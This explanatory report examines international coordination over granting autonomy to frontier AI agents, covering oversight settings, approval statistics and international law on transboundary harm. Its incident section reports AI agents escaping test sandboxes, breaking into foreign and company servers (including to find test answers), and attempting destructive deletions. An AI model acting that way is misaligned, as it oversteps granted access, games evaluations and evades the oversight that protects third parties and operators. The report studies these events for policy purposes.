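# International coordination over granting autonomy to frontier AI systems

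## What does it mean to give an AI system autonomy, and who decides now?

"Frontier AI" commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or generating images. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the frontier systems, and people across the world use them.

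Developers increasingly sell these systems as agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code environment or other software. For example, an agent with access to a user's mailbox can send an email that a chatbot would only draft. Someone therefore has to decide which actions the agent may take without a person's approval, and for how long. That range of action is the agent's autonomy. Human oversight consists of people approving the agent's actions, monitoring it, and keeping the power to stop or correct it. Removing or weakening any of these loosens oversight and so grants the agent more autonomy.

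AI agents that work over the internet can do damage outside their developer's country, and in 2026 some reached foreign systems that nobody had meant them to access. Yet the decision to loosen oversight usually belongs to one company, or to one company and its government. International coordination over autonomy concerns whether that should change and, if so, whether other countries should be warned, be consulted or have a veto before the decision takes effect.

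### The settings that make up autonomy

Capability and autonomy are easy to confuse, because better systems usually get more freedom. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can take separately. An agent that can do nothing except call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. A far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The same agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks, as Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a law firm's note for business clients, points out. In practice the decision breaks up into at least six settings:

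- the actions the agent may take, for instance whether it may only read files or may also delete them, spend money or write to outsiders;
- its access to tools and networks, including which passwords it holds and whether it can reach the open internet;
- how long it may work before a person looks in;
- which steps need approval, and whether the approver is a person or another program;
- how much of its activity someone records and reads, and whether they read it live or afterwards;
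- who can stop it, how fast, and whether the agent could interfere with the stop.

The settings interact, so how long an agent can safely run depends on what it can access. An agent with no network connection can run all night without endangering anyone outside the building, while one with an administrator's password may do serious harm in ten minutes. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* similarly concludes from the incidents of 2026 that risk depends on credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model.

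Engineers have long reduced such choices to a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. Feng and colleagues' version has five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver responds only when the agent meets a problem it cannot resolve or a step that needs permission, and an observer only watches.

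The paper illustrates the scale with one request, a study of generative AI's effect on the US economy, keeping the model and tools constant. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the third, the agent plans the research, does the reading and asks the user which literature to pursue. The scale suits product design, but it deliberately excludes tools and network access, which largely determine whether a mistake stays on the user's machine or reaches a computer abroad. An international rule based only on these levels would not cover those settings.

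### One agent, from approval to review

Some AI agents maintain a company's software by reading bug reports, editing the code, running tests and submitting the result. One example is Claude Code, from the US developer Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed figures on how people supervise it. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs.

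At the beginning of 2026, Claude Code by default required users to approve every action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding exercise in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but a person who approves two hundred prompts a day still provides little real oversight.

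Many users had already moved to supervising agents with the power to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (the period from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring, which is plausible, though the same pattern would appear if experienced users gave the agent harder tasks that went wrong more often.

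The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across new model releases, so it probably came not only from improved capability but also from people choosing to give the systems more autonomy.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans so that a separate automated classifier checks each action and allows or blocks it. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. By the definition above, the change still loosens human oversight, because a program now makes a check that a person used to make.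 If the company's numbers hold up outside its own trial, less human approval also meant fewer harmful actions, and anyone who wants to put such decisions under international control has to account for that.

Agents have the most autonomy when people review their work only after it is done. Anthropic describes one customer, Nuro, that leaves research agents running overnight and has staff review the finished code changes in the morning. Reviewers can still reject a code change that has not gone live, but they can do little about a sent email or a deleted database. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Agents take so many actions that even a small share can mean many irreversible ones, and both estimates came from a model that classified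 single actions without the context of the surrounding work.

The usual justification for giving an agent more autonomy is its record. The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of researchers, officials and company staff that Singapore convened in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its companion report on agents recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, because nobody can approve each step of a long chain of actions. Under this approach, autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default", and developers may relax the approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability.

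It is worth something that people from rival companies and countries could put their names to this. But the principle has no legal force, and it lets the people who build and deploy the agent judge whether it is reliable. The contributors also acknowledge that an agent could satisfy all their principles and still put people who have no part in its operation at risk. That group includes people in other countries.

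### Training, internal use, release and military use

Talk of "granting autonomy" runs together four decisions, which different people take at different times.

A developer first gives a model autonomy during training and testing, when it lets the unfinished system act in practice environments. The most important setting at this stage is whether those environments are actually cut off from the internet. The incidents that Biometric Update reviews all happened during testing, before the systems reached any customers.

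The company may then use the model on its own systems, to write code or run experiments. Nothing has gone on sale at this point, so product laws mostly don't apply, but the stakes can be high. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its internal Claude Code work. It reports that the classifier caught an agent that, in one long session, tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of chips.

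When a developer releases an AI system to customers, they share the decision about how much autonomy it has. The developer sets the available options and the default, and the customer chooses among them. Anthropic gave individual users the new default first and left it optional for large organisations, whose administrators could impose it or turn it off.

Governments decide on military use, and the developer may be only a supplier. Civilian rules often exclude military use; the EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Secrecy is the main obstacle to requiring disclosure. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes only that governments notify their own legislatures when they authorise offensive AI operations that could harm civilians, and it predicts that states will resist even this as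 an infringement on military secrecy. Getting states to notify rival governments would be much harder.

A developer can take back most grants of autonomy because it owns or rents the computers that run the model. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

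A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and together they make up the model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, strip out its safeguards with further training and connect it to any tools they like. The developer controls none of the six settings on those copies, and no company or government can later recall them all. By contrast, switching off a hosted agent stops it from deleting more data, although it does not restore what the agent has already deleted.

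### Who decides today

Outside the military, the developer decides how much autonomy to give an AI system, under its own policy and within the laws of the countries where it works and sells. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, which describes how a company will manage risks as its models improve. They found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. A company can rewrite its own policy, including any promise to pause.

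The law covers release more fully than other decisions about autonomy. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a signatory must confirm its risk framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must hold the model back. The signatory makes the initial assessment itself, but the EU has enforcement powers.

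Biometric Update contrasts a voluntary federal process in the United States with binding duties in California. Newer guidance covers the earlier stages. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that these practices are also voluntary.

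A developer's own government can overrule it, as the June directive showed, and does not have to ask anyone abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, urges governments in this position to publish their criteria and procedures, and to encourage developers to keep access open for allied states' cyber security agencies.

As of November 2026, no treaty in force requires a country to tell others before one of its developers loosens oversight of an AI system. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI and published by Just Security, argues that existing law gives states at least an arguable duty to take care that agents developed on their territory do not harm people elsewhere. Its survey of treaties, voluntary norms and international AI principles identifies no specific duty to give other countries advance notice.

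The EU's arrangement comes closest, since an American company that signs the Code has to open its risk framework to a foreign authority. But it applies only to sales in the EU, and the information goes to EU bodies, so it does nothing for Kenya or Brazil. Even with this arrangement, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Elsewhere, even reporting after the event is patchy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada and Switzerland.

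### From notification to joint approval

Proposals to give other countries a part in these decisions differ mainly in how much power they hand over, and they fall into four levels.

| Rung | What has to happen before oversight loosens | What another country can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer or its government tells other countries | Nothing |
| Consultation | It also hears their objections and responds to them | Nothing, though it may face delay and pressure |
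| Consent | Each country decides whether the system may enter its territory | Entry into that country |
| Joint approval | Several countries, or a body they set up, must agree | The loosening of oversight anywhere |

A consent rule applies at a border, when somebody wants to bring a system into a country. It would not have stopped the testing incidents of 2026, because nobody requests entry for an agent that breaks out of a test in one country and gets into a server in another. Joint approval could apply inside the developer's laboratory, but it would give foreign governments a veto over engineering choices that companies make every week. Anthropic, for example, announced its new default on 7 August and began applying it seven days later. No group of governments could usefully deliberate on every such change, so a workable scheme would have to pick out the few grants of autonomy large enough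 to matter abroad.

Even a duty to notify depends on what triggers it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that, in its own domestic scheme, if the duty begins only once a government has formally found that an operation meets the threshold, the government can avoid the duty by never making the finding. It proposes attaching the duty to the authorisation itself. Between countries, the same reasoning favours a trigger that outsiders could in principle check, such as connecting a model under test to the open internet or publishing its weights, over one that depends on the developer concluding that its system has become dangerous.

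## How do failures of autonomous AI cross borders?

An AI agent can harm people in another country in three ways. First, an agent running on its developer's own computers can get into a foreign system over the internet. Second, somebody can use a released product abroad or aim it at a target abroad. Third, people could lose control of an AI system so completely that every country suffers the effects. The record of 2026 includes clear cases of agents entering foreign systems and a growing number of attacks with AI products. Loss of control on a global scale has been forecast but has not happened.

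### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was testing an internal agent by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read both public and non-public files, between four and five in the morning of 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts that a minister released on 23 November.

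OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September, just under 83 days after the breach, they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay as 84 days, counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

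OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to learn of the breach, and at least 29 more to tell the agency. The company said it had spent the later period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A strict duty to report incidents might have cut the 29 days to a few, but only closer monitoring of the agent could have shortened the first 54.

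The Australian government then added its own delays. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email on 11 September, confirmed the flaw on the 15th and took the portal offline that evening. The office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard on the 19th. He announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and complained that the warning had come late and gone to a public mailbox. Sending a warning promptly helps little if it goes to a mailbox that is checked only once a day.

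On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded to a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company should have told the affected parties much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email. That admission matters more for international coordination than the loss of some health statistics, because it means the affected country depended on a foreign company to learn that anything had happened.

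OpenAI's test included questions about Australia, so the agents looked for the answers on Australian servers, without anyone at the company having to choose a foreign target. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* covers a September statement in which OpenAI said that research tasks often direct models towards authoritative public sources, and that this partly explains why some of the affected sites belong to governments and universities.

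### Other incidents during testing

The best-known incident of the year is harder to tie to one country. Hugging Face, an American company, runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online anyway, shared their findings on an improvised message board, and broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. The agents obtained limited private data. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved.

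Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring flagged it. One of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent break the rules by reaching the internet in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in July did not grasp its significance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher in Germany later traced probing of the platform back to 13 May, though he found no evidence of a breach at that point.

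Both companies are American, so the main harm stayed within one country. The agents took credentials from Hugging Face machines in four regions, some of which may have been abroad. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubt that the EU's AI Act covers tests before a model goes on sale, but a European Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market.

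A less famous episode almost certainly did cross a border. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki for German software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company did not acknowledge its silence about the posts until outside researchers published their findings. The known harm is vandalism and the work of cleaning it up, which the wiki's moderators had begun in June by deleting the pages.

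OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems in six of them, across three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed. Six runs is about one in 23,500. This rate applies only to Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and at that volume even a much lower rate would produce many incidents.

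Google had a similar case in May, when its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news report. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by an outside company, Irregular, because the target's made-up name happened to match a real domain.

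Governments' own testers have had accidents too. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with models from several developers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, which partly explains the 8% rate. The attempts failed, and the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports no known real-world harm. One of the two OpenAI actions involved GitHub, an American service, so some of the activity probably left Britain.

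| Incident | Developer | Where the agents ran | Target | Did harm cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI's internal systems | Australian government agency | Yes |
| Developer wiki, found by June | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI's training and tests | German wiki | Almost certainly |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI's research systems | US company with machines in four regions | Mainly domestic |
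| Anthropic's review, July | Anthropic (US) | An outside tester's systems | Three organisations | Not established |
| Gemini test, May | Google (US) | A test environment | Three companies | Not established |
| AISI's challenge, July | Anthropic and OpenAI (US) | A British government institute's systems | People and organisations online | Activity probably did; no known harm |

Developers can rent computers in many countries, so an agent may run outside the country where its developer has its offices. The companies' accounts mostly describe the machines by their function and don't name the country.

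There are probably more cross-border cases than these. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, and it generally withholds their names (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). Agents also tried and failed to hack government sites in the United States and Canada (Euronews, *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government*, 2026). Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI set limits even on the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, and the review covered only about a week (Fortune, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an agent would probably trigger a warning through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September.

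### AI products in foreign hands

In AISI's challenge, a British public body loosened the oversight of two American products. Any country whose companies or agencies use foreign AI systems can do the same, and this may harm its own people or a third country.

Other users intend the harm. On 25 November, Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its online system for export permits, including those for military goods. Canadian officials believe the attackers used AI tools. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. That is far more than anyone has measured in the testing incidents.

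The European Commission had detected an attack of this kind on 22 October and shut down several applications. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had also enabled an attack on the country's welfare department, as ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) reports. Canada has not linked its own case to either attack.

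The EU's cyber security team reportedly found that the hackers who attacked the Commission were using ARTEX, a freely available program that uses a language model to carry out attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has also seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use it, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). This is good evidence that once an autonomous tool is public, it spreads to users its makers cannot supervise.

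The Canadian case is weaker evidence about how much harm autonomy itself causes. Canadian officials say that many of the techniques were already well known and that AI mainly makes attackers faster, so some of the same damage might have occurred without AI. Canada has also not identified the attackers, so nobody has publicly shown that they were abroad. When a tool does exactly what its user wants, the relevant decision is whether to publish or sell it, because the user will remove any approval step that gets in the way.

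### Loss of control with global effects

In the gravest scenario, an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and does damage everywhere before they can stop it. Who suffered would then depend little on which country had released the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks such a catastrophe into steps. An AI system first does something hazardous, with serious real-world effects. The effects spread widely and attempts to intervene fail. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people cannot preserve or rebuild enough to recover. The paper argues that each step needs its own evidence, and that proof of one does not establish the next. Many scenarios depend on capabilities that no AI system has yet demonstrated, and the paper gives no probability of extinction.

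The Hugging Face breach is small-scale evidence for the early steps. Agents with separate tasks worked together, attacked a company unconnected to their test and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Intervention worked once people noticed. OpenAI stopped the test runs, locked away the main model's weights and delayed some training. But by then the agents had been back on the internet for about eleven days.

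OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If they do, more organisations will have to contain such systems. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures could occur in many places at once if essential institutions come to rely on the same few models. They also consider a slower failure, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Neither scenario has happened, and how policy should respond depends on how likely one thinks they are.

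### Who gains and who pays

A decision that harms outsiders creates what economists call an externality. Suppose a country gains 10 from loosening oversight of an AI system and expects harm of 6 at home and 9 abroad. Its government compares the 10 with the 6, finds the country 4 better off and proceeds. But the total harm is 15, so the world is 5 worse off. The government judged its own interests correctly, but the people harmed abroad had no part in the decision. A company deciding alone may count even less of the harm, because some of the harm at home falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers.

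The figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. In 2026 the measured foreign harm from tests that went wrong was small. Australia took down an ageing portal and set up a taskforce, and some wiki moderators had to delete thousands of pages. OpenAI's email also alerted Services Australia to a flaw that a criminal could have used. Most of the agents were running in tests, often with safeguards deliberately lowered, so the incidents are a poor guide to how products behave in ordinary use. Anyone who puts the harm abroad as high as 9 is therefore thinking mainly of deliberate attacks or a future loss of control.

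The benefits of autonomous AI cross borders too. Foreign businesses use the same agents, and foreign patients may benefit from research the agents speed up. Australia evidently sees something to gain. Information Age reported at the time of the October hearing that the country's cyber security agencies wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to train models there, partly to win "access and influence" over them.

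Suppose that other countries gain 7 from the decision in the example. The world now gains 17 and loses 15, so it is 2 better off if the government proceeds. But the other countries still lose 9, which leaves them 2 worse off. If they have a veto and consider only their own interests, they will use it, and the world will forgo the net gain. The developer state could instead pay them 3 out of its surplus of 4, which would leave each side 1 better off. This bargain is possible only if the other countries learn of the decision before it takes effect and both sides can roughly agree on the size of the harm.

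## What does international law already require?

States already have a duty not to let people use their territory to harm other countries. In environmental law, this duty now also includes assessing the risks of a dangerous project and warning neighbouring countries before it goes ahead. Courts and lawyers developed the duty to deal with factory smoke, sea mines and river pollution, and its application to software is uncertain.

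### The no-harm rule and due diligence

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, traces the rule to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, Canada, whose fumes damaged property across the border in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

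The Court widened the principle in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. It did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Under this ruling, a state may not allow its territory to be used for acts that violate any right of another state if its government knows or must know of those acts.

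In the Pulp Mills case (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached a 1975 treaty with Argentina. The treaty required both countries to inform a joint commission before approving works that might damage their shared river. Uruguay approved two pulp mills, in 2003 and 2005, without doing so, although the commission had asked for information several times. The court also described prevention as a customary rule, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty on the subject.

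Uruguay argued that the mill companies had briefed the commission themselves. The Court replied that information from companies could not replace information from the state that owed the duty. By the same reasoning, if the United States had a duty to inform Australia of the Medicare breach, OpenAI's email about it could not have fulfilled that duty.

In July 2025 the Court applied the rule to climate change in an advisory opinion. The opinion does not bind states but, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), gives authoritative guidance. The Court extended the duty to harm that builds up from many sources, even where nobody can isolate one state's share, and rejected some states' argument that the duty covered only direct harm across a border. That reasoning could help when an attack combines one country's model with another's computers. But the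 opinion concerns environmental harm, which an agent does not cause by breaking into a server.

The standard in all these environmental cases is due diligence. A state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but it does not break the rule merely because harm occurs. If the United States required developers to isolate their test systems and inspected them properly, and an agent escaped anyway, the United States would probably have met the standard. Its position would be much weaker if it had no effective rules.

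The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. According to its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), a state need not involve itself in a private company's operations, but it must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it. After pollution from the Sandoz company reached the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

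The commentary also cites the *Alabama* arbitration, which concerned warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal leaned towards the American view that higher stakes require greater care, and criticised Britain for overlooking a state's obligation to amend laws that are too weak. A government therefore cannot excuse itself just by showing that its own law allowed the company to act.

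The standard is higher for richer states, so it is probably demanding for the United States. It also rises with scientific knowledge. The Court called the climate standard "stringent" because the UN's scientific panel had put the risk beyond dispute, but experts agree much less about catastrophic risks from AI. Ignorance is now a weak excuse for smaller failures. The Commission asks what a properly informed observer ought to have foreseen, and since the incidents of 2026 any such observer knows that agents can escape from tests.

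### The 2001 articles, step by step

The Commission wrote its articles as a draft treaty, but states never turned them into one. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, as their former special rapporteur recalls (Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The articles themselves do not bind states, though some of them restate customary law. They remain the most complete model for a duty to warn and consult.

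Suppose a company wants to release an agent that works for days at a time with its own passwords and no human approval. If the articles cover it, the company's home state must require authorisation before the release. This requirement applies to existing activities as well as new ones, and any major change that may increase the risk needs fresh approval. One of the commentary's examples of such a change is the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Removing human approval from an agent already on sale would also count, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

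Before it decides, the state must ensure that someone assesses the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. The company may do the assessment itself, as AI developers do now, but the state must designate an authority to evaluate it and accepts responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it and send them the technical information behind the finding. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. AI companies can act much faster than that. Anthropic, for example, changed a default setting a week after announcing it.

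It is also unclear which states to notify, because an agent on the open internet might reach a server in any country. The commentary has partial answers, though they were written for other activities. A state that cannot identify all the states concerned in advance must notify the rest once it identifies them, and information that concerns many states can be shared through an international organisation.

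A state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, as long as it shares as much as it can. At a minimum, this would include a general description of the risk and the possible harm. A developer could keep its weights and training methods secret and still let its government report that an AI agent had escaped its test environment.

Any of the countries concerned can then ask for consultations, in which they look for safeguards that balance their interests. They weigh the size of the risk against the importance of the activity to the home state, and consider whether the company could do the same thing more safely and who is prepared to pay. A country that wants more protection than the home state has to provide can offer to cover part of the cost.

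If the talks fail, the home state may go ahead, though it must still take the other countries' interests into account. The Commission refused them a veto because the articles cover lawful activities that usually matter to the home state's economy. Under the dispute procedure, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), either side can demand an impartial fact-finding commission if they have not agreed within six months on how to settle the matter. The parties must consider its recommendations in good faith but need not follow them. The articles therefore go beyond notification by requiring consultation and a substantial delay, but they do not require joint approval.

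A country that has received no notice can start the process itself if it has reasonable, documented grounds for fearing significant harm. The home state must then notify it or explain why it has no duty to do so. If the country is still not satisfied, it can insist on consultations, during which the home state may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This would be the most useful provision for a country that suspects a foreign laboratory of running unsafe tests, but the country would need evidence, most of which came from the companies in 2026.

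### Which AI harms are "physical"?

The articles cover only activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The Commission included this limit to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policies. Under its commentary, the activity must also have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality. Stockpiling weapons is covered because the stockpile might explode by accident, not because somebody might fire the weapons in a war.

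Applied to AI, the limit produces an odd division.

| Harm abroad | Do the articles cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent running an automated laboratory at home releases a pathogen that spreads | Yes | The laboratory's work and the leak are both physical |
| An agent cuts the power to a foreign hospital | Disputed | People suffer physical harm, but running software may lack a physical quality |
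| An agent reads or deletes files on a foreign server | Probably not | The harm is to information |
| Criminals use published model weights to attack a foreign company | Probably not | The harm comes from other people's later use, as with stockpiled weapons |
| Agents disrupt foreign markets or jobs | No | The harm is economic |

A lawyer could object that software runs on physical machines and that deleting a file alters a disk. This objection is strongest for the hospital, where a narrow reading would leave deaths outside rules written to protect people. It is much weaker for stolen data, because almost any activity would count as physical on that view and the limit would exclude very little.

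The harm must also be "significant", which means it must be measurable by objective standards and more than just detectable, though it need not be serious. The Medicare breach would probably fail this test as well. The articles expressly cover risks that have a low probability of disaster. An AI system that might cause mass deaths by physical means therefore fits them better than most of the incidents that have happened so far, if an informed observer would consider the danger real.

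### Two treaties with narrower duties

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Sweden had detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. The convention requires a state to notify others immediately, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of an accident that may send a dangerous amount of radioactive material across a border. It covers companies' reactors as well as the state's own. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and each state must maintain a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

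The convention's duty applies only once a nuclear accident has happened. The convention does not oblige a state to consult its neighbours before it starts a reactor or relaxes operators' supervision of one. States accepted the convention within months of the disaster, partly because it did not restrict their nuclear programmes.

A similar treaty for AI would not help when the developer has not yet noticed an incident, as in the first weeks after the Medicare breach. Neighbouring states can measure radiation themselves, but may see no sign that a foreign AI agent has entered their systems. An AI treaty would therefore also need a duty to look for incidents and a reporting threshold that serves the same purpose as a radiation reading.

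The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also ensure that AI risks are assessed and managed, provide remedies for victims, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

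The convention lacks most of the provisions that a country worried about foreign AI agents would want. Parties have a general duty to cooperate and share information, but they do not have to notify other states before a release, and there is no procedure for consent. The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

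The convention had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). After Albania signed in June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still gave no entry-into-force date for the EU, so the convention apparently did not yet have enough ratifications. The United States signed in 2024, but a signature alone does not oblige it to carry out the treaty. China took no part in the negotiations.

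### Does due diligence apply in cyberspace?

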